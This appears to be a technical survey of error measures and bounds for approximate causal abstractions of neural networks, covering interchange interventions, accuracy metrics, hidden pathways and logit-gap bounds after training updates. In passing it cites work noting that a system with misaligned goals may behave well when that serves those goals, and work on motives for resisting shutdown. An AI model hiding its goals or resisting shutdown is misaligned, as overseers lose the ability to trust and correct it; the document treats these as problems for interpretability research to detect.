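# Error bounds for approximate causal abstractions of a neural network under repeated training updates

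## Networks, high-level models and the map between them

A causal abstraction is a small causal model that describes a larger system in less detail, but accurately enough that intervening on the small model predicts what the matching intervention would do to the large system. Scientists use such descriptions when they reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas instead of the motions of its molecules. Since about 2020, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, have used causal abstractions to test claims about the steps by which a network computes its output. In this work, the large system is the network, and an experimenter can read and overwrite any of its internal values. The small model may be an algorithm with a few variables, or a model of what an agent believes and wants.

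In practice, a network almost always matches its high-level model only approximately, and developers usually keep training the network after someone has tested the match. An error bound in this setting is a proved limit on how large the mismatch can be after that further training.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that fixes its value. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variables B₁ and B₂ equal 1 when the corresponding bulb shines, and L equals 1 when there is light in the room. Circumstances outside the model settle whether each bulb is on and whether there is daylight, E. The equation for the light is

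L = B₁ OR B₂ OR E.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, unscrewing the first bulb is the intervention B₁ = 0. At night, with the second bulb off, this changes L from 1 to 0, but by day it changes nothing.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. If we find the room dark, we can infer that both bulbs are off, but if we make it dark by other means (setting L = 0), we learn nothing about the bulbs, because L does not appear in the bulbs' equations. Rubenstein and colleagues also include the list of permitted interventions in the model. In their example nobody can reach the switch, so the list contains removing either bulb, removing both and doing nothing.

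A feedforward network fits this definition without modification. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs. The equation for each activation applies a fixed non-linear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so the weights are part of the equations. Feeding the network an input is an intervention on the input variables, and overwriting an activation is an intervention on an internal variable.

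Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out a network small enough to follow by hand. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four and one output. The non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Given inputs of 0 or 1, the first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

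If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both zero; if not, one of them is 1. The same holds for the second pair. Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers then compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

which is 0 when a and b agree and 0.01 when they differ.

A much shorter description is that the network computes whether the first two inputs are the same, whether the last two are the same, and then whether those two answers agree. As a causal model, this has two intermediate variables, S₁ and S₂, and an output Z, each of them true or false. This causal model is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model.

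### The square of arrows

The abstraction map τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the circuit so that the two can be compared. In the example, τ copies the inputs, sets S₁ to true when h₁ = h₂, S₂ to true when h₃ = h₄, and Z to true when y ≤ 0, and ignores the second hidden layer. A companion map ω translates interventions, so overwriting h₃ and h₄ with zeros becomes setting S₂ to true.

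The circuit is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the agreed list,

τ(network run under i) = circuit run under ω(i).

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) explains the equation as a requirement that two routes from the same starting point give the same result. One route runs the network and then translates the result. The other translates the intervention and then runs the high-level model.

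```
intervention ω(i)  ── run the high-level model ──▶  high-level state
       ▲                                                  ▲
       │ ω                                                │ τ
       │                                                  │
intervention i     ── run the network ──────────▶  network state
```

A plausible summary can fail this requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total but different rates of disease. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect for a high-level model to predict, which is why experiments on diet contradicted one another.

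Rubenstein and colleagues stated the requirement for probability distributions and put few restrictions on ω. Beckers and Halpern showed that this makes the definition too permissive. In one of their examples, model A has a variable X₂ that copies X₁. In model B the two variables are causally unrelated, but the only permitted interventions set both to the same value. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω maps "set X₁" to "set both", each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, although only A contains a causal link between the variables. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ and require that τ reach every high-level state.

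To derive ω from τ, we fix some low-level variables, collect all the low-level states compatible with those values, and apply τ to each state. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, ω maps the low-level intervention to the high-level intervention that sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model keeps only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group translates to setting that group's total, but fixing one person's vote has no translation because it doesn't correspond to any setting of the totals.

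For networks, the usual form of τ works the same way, with neurons in place of voters. Each high-level variable has its own cluster of neurons and its own rule for computing its value from that cluster. τ does not depend on the remaining neurons.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

An experimenter can write any number into an activation, including many that would never occur there. If an experimenter writes 1 into both h₃ and h₄ in the thirteen-variable network, the result is a combination that no input can produce. The two values are equal, so τ makes S₂ true, but the later layers respond as if the second pair differed. With x₁ = x₂, the output is 0.02, while the circuit predicts 0. The abstraction is exact only on values that the network can produce. For neural networks, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that it may be more natural to consider only interventions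 with values that arise in the model.

An interchange intervention meets this condition by construction. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but replaces some of its activations with the values they take on a second input, the source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, demonstrate the method on hierarchical equality, the task that the circuit above solves, with shapes in place of zeros and ones. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise.

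| Run | First pair | Second pair | S₁ | S₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | same | different | False |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | different | same | False |
| Base, with S₂ taken from source | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | same | same | True |

The last row is the high-level prediction. To test it, Geiger and colleagues assign the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to S₁ and the other four to S₂. They run the source input and record the values of the S₂ neurons. Then they run the base input with the S₂ neurons set to those values and let the later layers compute as usual. The network's output changes to True.

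In the thirteen-variable network, base input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives a first hidden layer of (0, 0, 0, 1) and an output of 0.01, which τ maps to False. Source input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives a first hidden layer of (1, 0, 0, 0) and the same output. Copying h₃ and h₄ from the source run into the base run produces (0, 0, 0, 0) and an output of 0, which τ maps to True. The patched neurons carried over the result of the second comparison. They cannot simply have carried over the source's answer, because neither input yields True by itself.

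A single agreement between the network and the algorithm is only one piece of evidence that they match. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with a single source, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues built their network by hand to match the algorithm, and confirmed in code that it does so for every combination. Large networks have too many combinations to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report how often the outputs agree. The next section covers this score and other measures of error.

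Gradient descent tends to spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that the search for separate clusters of neurons failed in a network trained on hierarchical equality. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates was enough to reveal the variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which learns the rotation by gradient descent, and found perfect alignments for simple equality relations. The rotation is then part of τ, and it was fitted to data from one particular set of weights.

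Geiger, Harding and Icard see reasons to keep a simple high-level model that matches the network imperfectly, even though one could always add an exception for each input it gets wrong. The simple model may predict better in new cases, and it lets us say that the network has made a mistake, for instance by treating two different shapes as the same. Anyone who keeps the simple model then has to track an error term.

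### Goal models

A goal model is a high-level model whose variables stand for preferences, beliefs and choices. For example, an agent might face two doors, with a red parcel behind one and a blue parcel behind the other. *Preference* is the colour the agent wants, and *Belief* is the door it thinks the red parcel is behind. *Choice* is the door it goes to, which is the one given by *Belief* if it wants red and the other one if it wants blue.

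An agent that goes left may want red and believe that red is on the left, or it may want blue and believe that red is on the right. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which, but we can find out by setting *Belief* to "left" from outside, because the first agent still goes left and the second now goes right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the same ambiguity as a reason to look inside a system: one with misaligned goals may behave well when that serves those goals. Richer goal models replace the two-valued variables with probabilities and utilities. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a general template with chance, decision and utility variables, in which the agent's task is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

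Some evidence suggests that real networks contain variables of this sort. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels that track the location of the cheese in a maze, and could steer which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with 32 billion parameters and located 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next step of a programming task. Transplanting that output from a Python context into a C++ one triggered the same operation in up to 96% of cases. But the model still carried out the step largely as before when they cut those 122 heads off from the task description, and its performance fell sharply only when they cut off a broader set of 250. A goal model that places the sub-goal in the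 122 heads is therefore a good approximation, but it does not correctly predict the effect of cutting them off from the task description.

High-level models appeal to developers because the questions people ask about safety are about goals. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab notes that one can recite every operation in a network and still not know whether it is safe to deploy. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a condition meant to remove one motive for resisting shutdown, under which the agent prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The condition takes one line to state in terms of preferences, but nobody knows how to write it as a condition on billions of weights.

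Proofs are also shorter at that level. Checking four cases is enough to prove that the agent with the two doors never picks the door it believes the unwanted parcel is behind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked with actual weights, proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They devised 102 proof strategies and identified the compounding of small unexplained errors as a key obstacle.

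But the developer needs more than a proof about the goal model. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a property proved for a simplified network carries over to the original only with a second proof, about the relation between the two. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the standard approach when that relation is approximate: prove a version of the property on the abstract model that accounts for the distance between the models, which makes the guarantee only as reliable as the figure for that distance.

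That figure holds only for the weights on which it was measured, and the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how the figure will change. The thirteen-variable network shows this, though the calculation is not in the paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard. Doubling every weight in the first layer doubles the hidden values and raises the output for disagreeing pairs from 0.01 to 0.02, but the circuit still matches exactly. If the first layer is left as it was and just two weights in the last layer move from −0.99 to −1, the hidden layer still encodes both comparisons, but the output is 0 for every input. The network then always answers True, and the circuit is wrong on half of all inputs. A developer who tested a goal model last month and has trained the network every day since has the same problem, but cannot check by hand whether a mismatch that was small on the day of the test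 is still small.

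## Measures of abstraction error

Every measure of abstraction error starts from the gap between two results of a single intervention, one computed in the network and then mapped to the high-level model, the other computed directly in the high-level model. The measures differ in which variables they compare and in how they combine thousands of these gaps into one number. Both choices affect what a developer can conclude from a small error.

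### From single gaps to one number

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, treat the intervention i separately from the context u, meaning whatever outside circumstances settle. With a network, the input can serve as the context and an overwritten activation as the intervention. Write L(u, i) for the state that the network reaches in context u under intervention i, and H(·, ·) for the same thing in the high-level model. The gap is

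e(i, u) = d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ),

where τ_U translates contexts and d is a distance between high-level states. The worst-case error is the largest gap:

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over i and u of e(i, u).

The minimum selects the translation of contexts that gives the high-level model the smallest error. Fixing in advance which inputs correspond to which high-level inputs therefore gives an error that is the same or larger. Beckers and colleagues call the high-level model a τ-α approximate abstraction if d_τ is at most α, and setting α = 0 recovers the exact definition. Such a bound means that the high-level prediction is off by at most α for every input and permitted intervention.

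The user chooses the distance d. Beckers and colleagues describe a model with variables for gender and height, in which a researcher who isn't interested in gender gives it zero weight. Similarly, if the distance for a goal model puts all the weight on *Choice*, the error can be zero even though the network's *Belief* is nothing like the model's.

A maximum also counts a freak case as heavily as a common one. In principle, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody who predicts the effect of a thermostat has that in mind. Beckers and colleagues therefore add versions for models with a probability distribution over contexts. The expected version averages over contexts but still takes the worst intervention:

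min over τ_U of max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) e(i, u).

The tail version puts the probability of a serious miss in place of the average:

max over i of Pr( e(i, u) ≥ β ).

They write out this formula for two models that differ only in their equations, and note that the form for abstractions is analogous. With it, a developer can say that no permitted intervention produces a miss of β or more on more than a given share of inputs. For cases like the thermostat they also average over the low-level interventions i that could carry out a high-level intervention j, weighted by how likely each is:

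min over τ_U of max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) e(i, u).

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, compare how often each outcome occurs. For a set of high-level variables X to intervene on and a set Y to observe, they take the distribution of Y that the low-level model gives after translation, and the distribution that the high-level model gives. The interventional consistency error is the supremum, over all such pairs X and Y, of the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two. For distributions P and Q with average M, that distance is

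JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ).

It is 0 when P and Q are equal and 1 when they have no outcome in common. A small value supports claims about frequencies, such as the share of runs that end in a refusal, but not claims about a particular run. Zennaro and colleagues point out this limit when they discuss fairness to individual patients.

They also show that a model can reach zero error by being too simple. In their example, a laboratory matches its detailed model of smoking and lung cancer to a model with two variables, smoking and health, and the error is about 0.385. Matching the detailed model to a single variable brings the error to 0, because no cause and effect remain to compare. An error value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the high-level model predicts. Zennaro and colleagues add measures of information loss for this purpose, one of which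 compares the low-level mechanism with the path up to the high-level model and back down.

Geiger and colleagues put these measures into one scheme:

S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(L_i), H_ω(i) ).

Here the intervention i also sets the input, Sim compares two high-level states, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. In one example, the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. The high-level sum is off by 10 when the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and is correct otherwise. The mean error is therefore 4.5, although no single error has that value.

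Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the case where Sim is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not, and S is the mean:

IIA = Pr over i ~ P ( output of τ(L_i) = output of H_ω(i) ).

An IIA of 0.98 means that the high-level model has a 98% chance of predicting the network's output under an intervention drawn from P.

### A thousand interventions, twenty failures

A hypothetical example shows how far these numbers can diverge. A network imperfectly matches the circuit with variables S₁, S₂ and Z from the equality task. An experimenter has 50 base inputs and 20 patches, each a set of activations recorded on some source input. Ten patches translate to "set S₂ to true" and ten to "set S₂ to false". S₁ is true on half the inputs, so under any patch the circuit predicts True for 25 inputs and False for 25. All 1,000 combinations of input and patch are permitted and equally likely.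 The gap is 0 when the network's output matches the circuit's prediction and 1 when it doesn't.

Suppose 20 combinations fail, each because the network answers False instead of True. The failures may all occur under one patch, or one may occur under each patch.

| Measure | All 20 failures under one patch | One failure under each patch |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Worst-case error | 1 | 1 |
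| Expected error, worst patch | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Expected error, worst high-level intervention | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, worst patch | 0.38 | 0.02 |

In both columns, the worst-case error is at its maximum and IIA is high, so neither measure distinguishes a patch that fails on 40% of inputs from sparse, scattered failures. The expected error does distinguish them, but averaging it over the ten patches that implement the same high-level intervention hides most of the difference.

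The tail version would give the same figures as the expected error here, because every gap is 0 or 1. The two measures can differ when gaps take values in between. A patch that misses by 0.4 on all 50 inputs has an expected error of 0.4, the same as a patch that misses by 1 on 20 inputs and matches the other 30 exactly. But the probability of a miss of 0.5 or more is 0 for the first patch and 0.4 for the second.

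The Jensen–Shannon distance depends on the direction of the mistakes. If the bad patch turned ten predicted Trues into False and ten predicted Falses into True, the network would still answer True on 25 inputs and False on 25, so the distance would be 0 even though 20 of the 50 answers were wrong.

IIA only weakly limits individual failures. If an intervention has probability p under P, its expected gap is at most (1 − IIA)/p. With an IIA of 0.98, this bound is informative only for interventions with probability above 0.02. Each combination in the example has probability 0.001, so the bound is 20, but the gap can never exceed 1.

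It often helps to split the inputs into a region that the high-level model explains well and a region that it explains badly. Overall IIA is the average of the regional scores, weighted by the probability of each region. Suppose that in the second column of the table all 20 failures fall on two inputs, ten on each. The score is then 1 on the other 48 inputs and 0.5 on those two, and

0.98 = 48/50 × 1 + 2/50 × 0.5.

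Separate scores for each input are far more useful here than the single figure of 0.98, since a developer can rely on the circuit for 48 inputs and set it aside for the other two. They are less useful when one patch causes all 20 failures, because the failures then fall on 20 different inputs. Each of those inputs scores 0.95, and only the other 30 are free of error.

For any such split, the developer needs a rule that assigns an input to its region without running the interventions first, or the split won't help with new inputs. The developer also has to check the split on fresh interventions, because anyone can get a perfect score by excluding the failures after seeing them.

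### The choice of interventions

If F is the set of interventions that fail, then IIA = 1 − P(F), where the experimenter chooses P, the distribution of interventions. In the first column of the table, the same network and circuit score 0.80 if the experimenter draws the bad patch half of the time, 1 if the experimenter never draws it, and 0 if the experimenter draws only the 20 failing combinations. For two distributions P and Q, the scores differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of interventions. An IIA measured in the laboratory is therefore a reliable estimate of the IIA in deployment only to the extent that the two distributions of interventions are close.

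A careless choice of P can also make a poor match look good. Suppose someone wrongly assigns S₂ to neurons that have no effect on the output. Patching them changes nothing, and the circuit also predicts no change whenever base and source have the same value of S₂. With balanced inputs this happens half the time, so the assignment scores 0.5. If 90% of the sampled pairs share their value of S₂, it scores 0.9. When base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note.

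Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, measured this effect on image classifiers. Each picture shows three handwritten digits in coloured ink. The first digit selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise, and the network must classify whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the intended high-level model, the network forms one percept of each digit based on its shape. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained three networks on pictures in which large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. All three networks classified every held-out picture correctly, but they had learned to use the ink colour.

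The researchers then edited the pictures and scored each edit by how much it changed them. Recolouring a digit scores the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and swapping a digit for one of the other size scores 1. The intended model mispredicted the network's output probability by more than 0.05 in 6% of cases among edits with a total score of at most 0.5, and in 32% of cases among edits with a total score of at most 1. Testing only the smaller edits would have given an error rate less than a fifth as high for the same networks and model.

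More pictures of the original kind would not have exposed the problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any auditor who only observes. If two candidate models agree on every observable picture, the auditor has the same evidence in both cases and must give the same report. By the triangle inequality, for at least one candidate, that report is off by at least half the distance between the two. For these pictures the bound is 0.16 in expected output probability, however many the auditor sees.

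To fix this, Khanzadeh and colleagues choose interventions on which the remaining candidates make different predictions. The auditor runs the smallest such intervention, discards the candidates that predicted its result wrongly, and repeats this until the remaining candidates' predictions differ by at most a tolerance ε on every permitted intervention of size up to R. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining candidate is then within ε of the network on those interventions. This is in effect a worst-case bound on output error for small interventions. For R = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the auditor needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture, out of about 212 permitted ones. They checked the bound by running all permitted interventions, and it held in all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates. However, the networks were easy to audit because they exposed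 each percept in a single unit.

### What an IIA of one leaves open

Even if every sampled interchange intervention succeeds, the intermediate variables may disagree. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) gives a minimal example. The low-level system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the proposed high-level model has M = 3x and Z = ⅔M + 3. With base x = 1 and source x = 4, patching m from the source gives m = 8 and z = 11, and patching M in the high-level model gives M = 12 and Z = 11. The outputs agree for every pair of inputs, although the high-level model gives the wrong value for m.

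Whether this mismatch matters depends on τ. Geiger and colleagues build the map for an interchange analysis by matching the values that the two models take on the same input, so m = 8 translates to M = 12 and the two models agree exactly. The mismatch is real only if someone has fixed the meaning of m independently, which is often the case with a goal model. A guarantee that the agent asks for help whenever its *Belief* is below 0.9 requires the correct value of *Belief*, not only correct outputs.

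A perfect score can also conceal a part of the network that the map leaves out. In another case from Méloux and colleagues, the proposed model is a chain from X through M to Y, and the map ignores two low-level variables, a and b. The system actually computes

y = m OR (a XOR b).

In ordinary runs a and b are both 0, so y equals m, and patching m produces exactly the predicted output. Detecting the second route to y requires disturbing a or b.

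Three of the networks of Khanzadeh and colleagues have a fault of this type. They contain the unit that the high-level model treats as the pointer's percept, but they select the left or right digit with a second encoder that lies outside the map, so overwriting the percept has no effect. All the candidate models predicted an effect, and because the auditing method looks only for disagreement among candidates, this error did not trigger a check. When the permitted interventions included overwriting the percept and the cost limit was 1, 97% of the certificates were wrong. Twenty randomly chosen interventions refuted 69% of those.

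### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that covers both intermediate variables and neglected parts. The Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) is the average, over high-level interventions ν, matching low-level interventions μ and contexts u, of

D( H(Y | τ_U(u), ν), τ(L(Y | u, μ)) ),

where Y can be any set of high-level variables, including intermediate ones, and D is a measure of dissimilarity. In the top-down variant, the experimenter draws ν first and then picks one of the low-level interventions that carry it out. In the bottom-up variant, the experimenter draws μ and translates it upwards.

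The most important addition is a dummy variable Φ, which stands for everything the map leaves out. When the draw includes Φ, the experimenter overwrites the unmapped variables with random values. Under the high-level model this should make no difference, so any change in the translated result adds to the error. In the example with a and b, the random values sometimes differ, which makes y equal 1 when m is 0 and increases the error.

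Méloux and colleagues compared CAE with other measures on ten systems for which experts agree on the right high-level description. The systems include a gas of simulated particles (with the gas laws as its high-level model), a population of predators and prey, a gene network, logic circuits and a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They also made wrong descriptions of each system by altering the high-level model, the map or the conditions. They computed more than thirty metrics and required a score of at most 0.10 for a right description and at least 0.15 for a wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures based on causal abstraction did best. Measures that compare only outputs, input sensitivities or the information in the representations did not consistently separate right descriptions from wrong ones.

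The evaluation also includes six small test cases, two of which are described above. Only CAE detected the fault in all six. Without the dummy variable, CAE missed the hidden route through a and b, as well as a case in which an unmapped food supply affects the number of prey. IIA detected the fault in two of the six.

The benchmark's version of IIA seems to differ from the published definition, so the count of two is less informative about IIA than the individual cases are. In one case that IIA reportedly missed, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the proposed model has y depend on x alone, as y = 3x + 2. With base x = 0 and source x = 1, patching m = 3 into the base run gives y = 5, but the model predicts 2. An interchange intervention as Geiger and colleagues define it should expose this fault. In another case, the wrong model differs from the right one only at M =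 1, a value that no input produces. Interchange interventions therefore never set M to 1, yet the benchmark counts the fault as detected.

The evidence for CAE is also limited. Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have any unmapped variables, so the test with Φ has none to disturb in the other eight. The only neural network in the set is a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known sorting program. It is still unknown how CAE behaves on networks that learned their weights from data and have thousands of neurons outside the map.

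Méloux and colleagues found that about 30 sampled interventions were enough to distinguish correct from incorrect descriptions in most systems. This holds for frequent faults. For the compiled transformer, they wrote a high-level model that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest of ℓ tokens, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, the number of draws needed to find a fault is proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of interventions it affects. For the 20 failures in 1,000, a sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of containing at least one failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes 149 draws.

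### Activations that no input produces

Overwriting neurons with random values can put the network into states that it never enters by itself. Interchange interventions can do this too, because although every value they write comes from a real run, the combination of patched and unpatched values may never occur in one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared activations before and after several common kinds of intervention and found clear departures from the natural distribution for each kind, including interchange interventions with a learned rotation.

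Some departures are harmless. The later layers may not respond to the direction in which the activation moved. Or they may respond only to the sign of a quantity, in which case an unusual magnitude makes no difference. Other departures switch on what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their example has four activations h₁ to h₄ that feed three ReLU units:

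r₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5), r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "class A" if the sum of the three is positive. Natural inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 (from r₁) and 0.5 (from r₂). Natural inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), with sums of 0. The unit r₃ is 0 in all four cases.

To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so r₁ and r₂ are both 0, r₃ is 0.5, and the network answers "class A". The test counts as a success, but only because of r₃, which plays no role in how the network recognises class A. Moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations reduces the sum to 0 and removes the effect.

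Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that the damage can also go undetected. They add a context value v and a third possible answer, C. After the same patch, the network answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above 0.75. Without the patch, no value of v below 1 leads to C. An experimenter who tested only inputs with v below 0.75 would record a perfect score and miss the change. Finding such cases reliably would require testing every context, which they consider infeasible.

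A patch with unnatural values can also produce the wrong output even when the high-level model describes all ordinary runs correctly. CAE is vulnerable to this problem because it calls for random values. Méloux and colleagues saw a mild form of it when M = 1, where disturbing the unmapped variables raised the error of the correct description and made it harder to tell from the wrong one.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any unit that becomes active only under intervention, and they tried a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the penalty cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.043 to 0.024, while IIA barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.977. An experimenter could not have distinguished the two sets of interventions from IIA alone. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from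 natural activations, and Grant and colleagues report that they have no reliable way to distinguish them.

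## What a single training update can do to the error

An update here means any change to the weights, whether from a single gradient step or a whole fine-tuning run. The high-level model and the map τ stay fixed. A developer who knows the error before the update, and roughly how far the update moved the network, wants to bound the error afterwards.

### How far τ stretches a change

Beckers and colleagues prove such a limit for a network that matched its high-level model exactly before the change. Write L for the old network and L′ for the updated one, and suppose that their states are never more than α apart:

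d_L( L(u, i), L′(u, i) ) ≤ α for every permitted intervention i and context u.

The distance d_L compares states of the network, while abstraction error uses a distance d_H between high-level states, and Beckers and colleagues point out that the two may be unrelated. Their Proposition 5.2 connects them through a stretch factor,

k = max over i and u of d_H( τ(L(u, i)), τ(L′(u, i)) ) / d_L( L(u, i), L′(u, i) ),

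which leaves out cases where both networks reach the same state. The high-level model then describes L′ with an error of at most kα.

Suppose a high-level variable is the sum of 100 activations and d_L is ordinary Euclidean distance. Then k is at most 10, and it reaches 10 when all 100 activations move by the same amount. If the variable is their average instead, k is at most 0.1, but the variable's values are also 100 times smaller, so the possible error is the same relative to those values.

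Few networks match exactly to begin with. Beckers and colleagues do not state a version for a network that already has an error, but it follows from the triangle inequality:

d_τ(L′, H) ≤ d_τ(L, H) + kα.

To prove it, take the translation of contexts τ_U that gives L its smallest error. For any permitted i and any u,

d_H( τ(L′(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ) ≤ d_H( τ(L′(u, i)), τ(L(u, i)) ) + d_H( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ).

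The first term on the right is at most kα, by the definitions of k and α, and the second is at most d_τ(L, H). The left side is therefore at most kα + d_τ(L, H) for every i and u, including the worst case. If another translation of contexts fits L′ better, the error of L′ is even lower and the bound still holds, which completes the proof.

Swapping L and L′ changes neither k nor α, so the error cannot fall by more than kα either. The same argument works for the expected error, with the average movement of the translated state in place of kα. For a long fine-tuning run, α depends only on the first and last networks, so it is small if the network changes a lot during the run but ends close to where it started.

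The proposition is awkward to use as a forecast, though, because computing k requires running both networks under every permitted intervention and translating the results, which is enough to measure the new error directly. To bound the error in advance, we need a number K such that, for any two states the networks might reach, τ never places them more than K times as far apart as they were. Such a K is called a Lipschitz constant of τ. Sums, averages and rotations have one, but a map with a threshold does not.

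### Thresholds and logit gaps

In the thirteen-variable network, moving two last-layer weights from −0.99 to −1 changed only the output, and only by 0.01, but this turned False into True for disagreeing pairs. If the distance between True and False is 1, then α is 0.01 and k is 100. If the two weights had started at −0.9999, α would have been 0.0001 and k would have been 10,000. Because k grows without limit as the starting weights get closer to −1, no finite K covers all such cases.

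Beckers and colleagues assume that every variable has finitely many values, which keeps k finite. A network on a computer technically meets this assumption, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are only about 10⁻⁷ apart, so k could be around ten million.

A small movement matters here only if the network was already close to the threshold, so it makes more sense to measure that closeness. A classifier or language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer and gives the answer with the highest logit. Let the logit gap m be the difference between the highest and second-highest logits under a given intervention. If every logit moves by less than m/2, the highest falls by less than m/2 and the others rise by less than m/2, so the answer stays the same. For example, if the logits are 3 and 2, moving each by 0.4 brings them to 2.6 and 2.4 at worst.

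The high-level model's predictions don't change in an update, so an interchange intervention that succeeded before can fail afterwards only if the network's answer flips. If no logit moves by more than ε under any sampled intervention, then

IIA(L′) ≥ IIA(L) − Pr( m ≤ 2ε ).

The drop is at most the share of interventions with a logit gap of 2ε or less. Counting only those that succeeded before the update can tighten this bound.

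Often a developer can limit the movement of the logits only on average. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves a version for that case. Asiaee compares a network with a smaller one in which simple functions replace some of the units, but the argument works for any two networks with the same set of answers, including the same network before and after training. The share of interventions on which they disagree is at most

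Pr( m ≤ 2ε ) + D/ε²,

where D is the average squared length of the change in the vector of logits. This holds for every ε, so one can pick the most favourable value. Suppose D is 0.01 and 3% of interventions have a logit gap of 1 or less. With ε = 0.5 the limit is 0.03 + 0.04, and IIA falls by at most 7 percentage points.

The logit gaps have to be measured on patched runs, because ordinary runs can make the error look much smaller than it is. Asiaee removed units from the second hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested how often the smaller network agreed with the original under interchange interventions (IIA). Going from 384 to 256 of the original 512 units lowered test accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.0%, but lowered IIA from 0.952 to 0.782. This is probably because a patched run mixes activations from two images and so tends to produce a less decisive answer.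 Removing units isn't training, but a developer who checks only test accuracy after an update could miss a similar drop in IIA.

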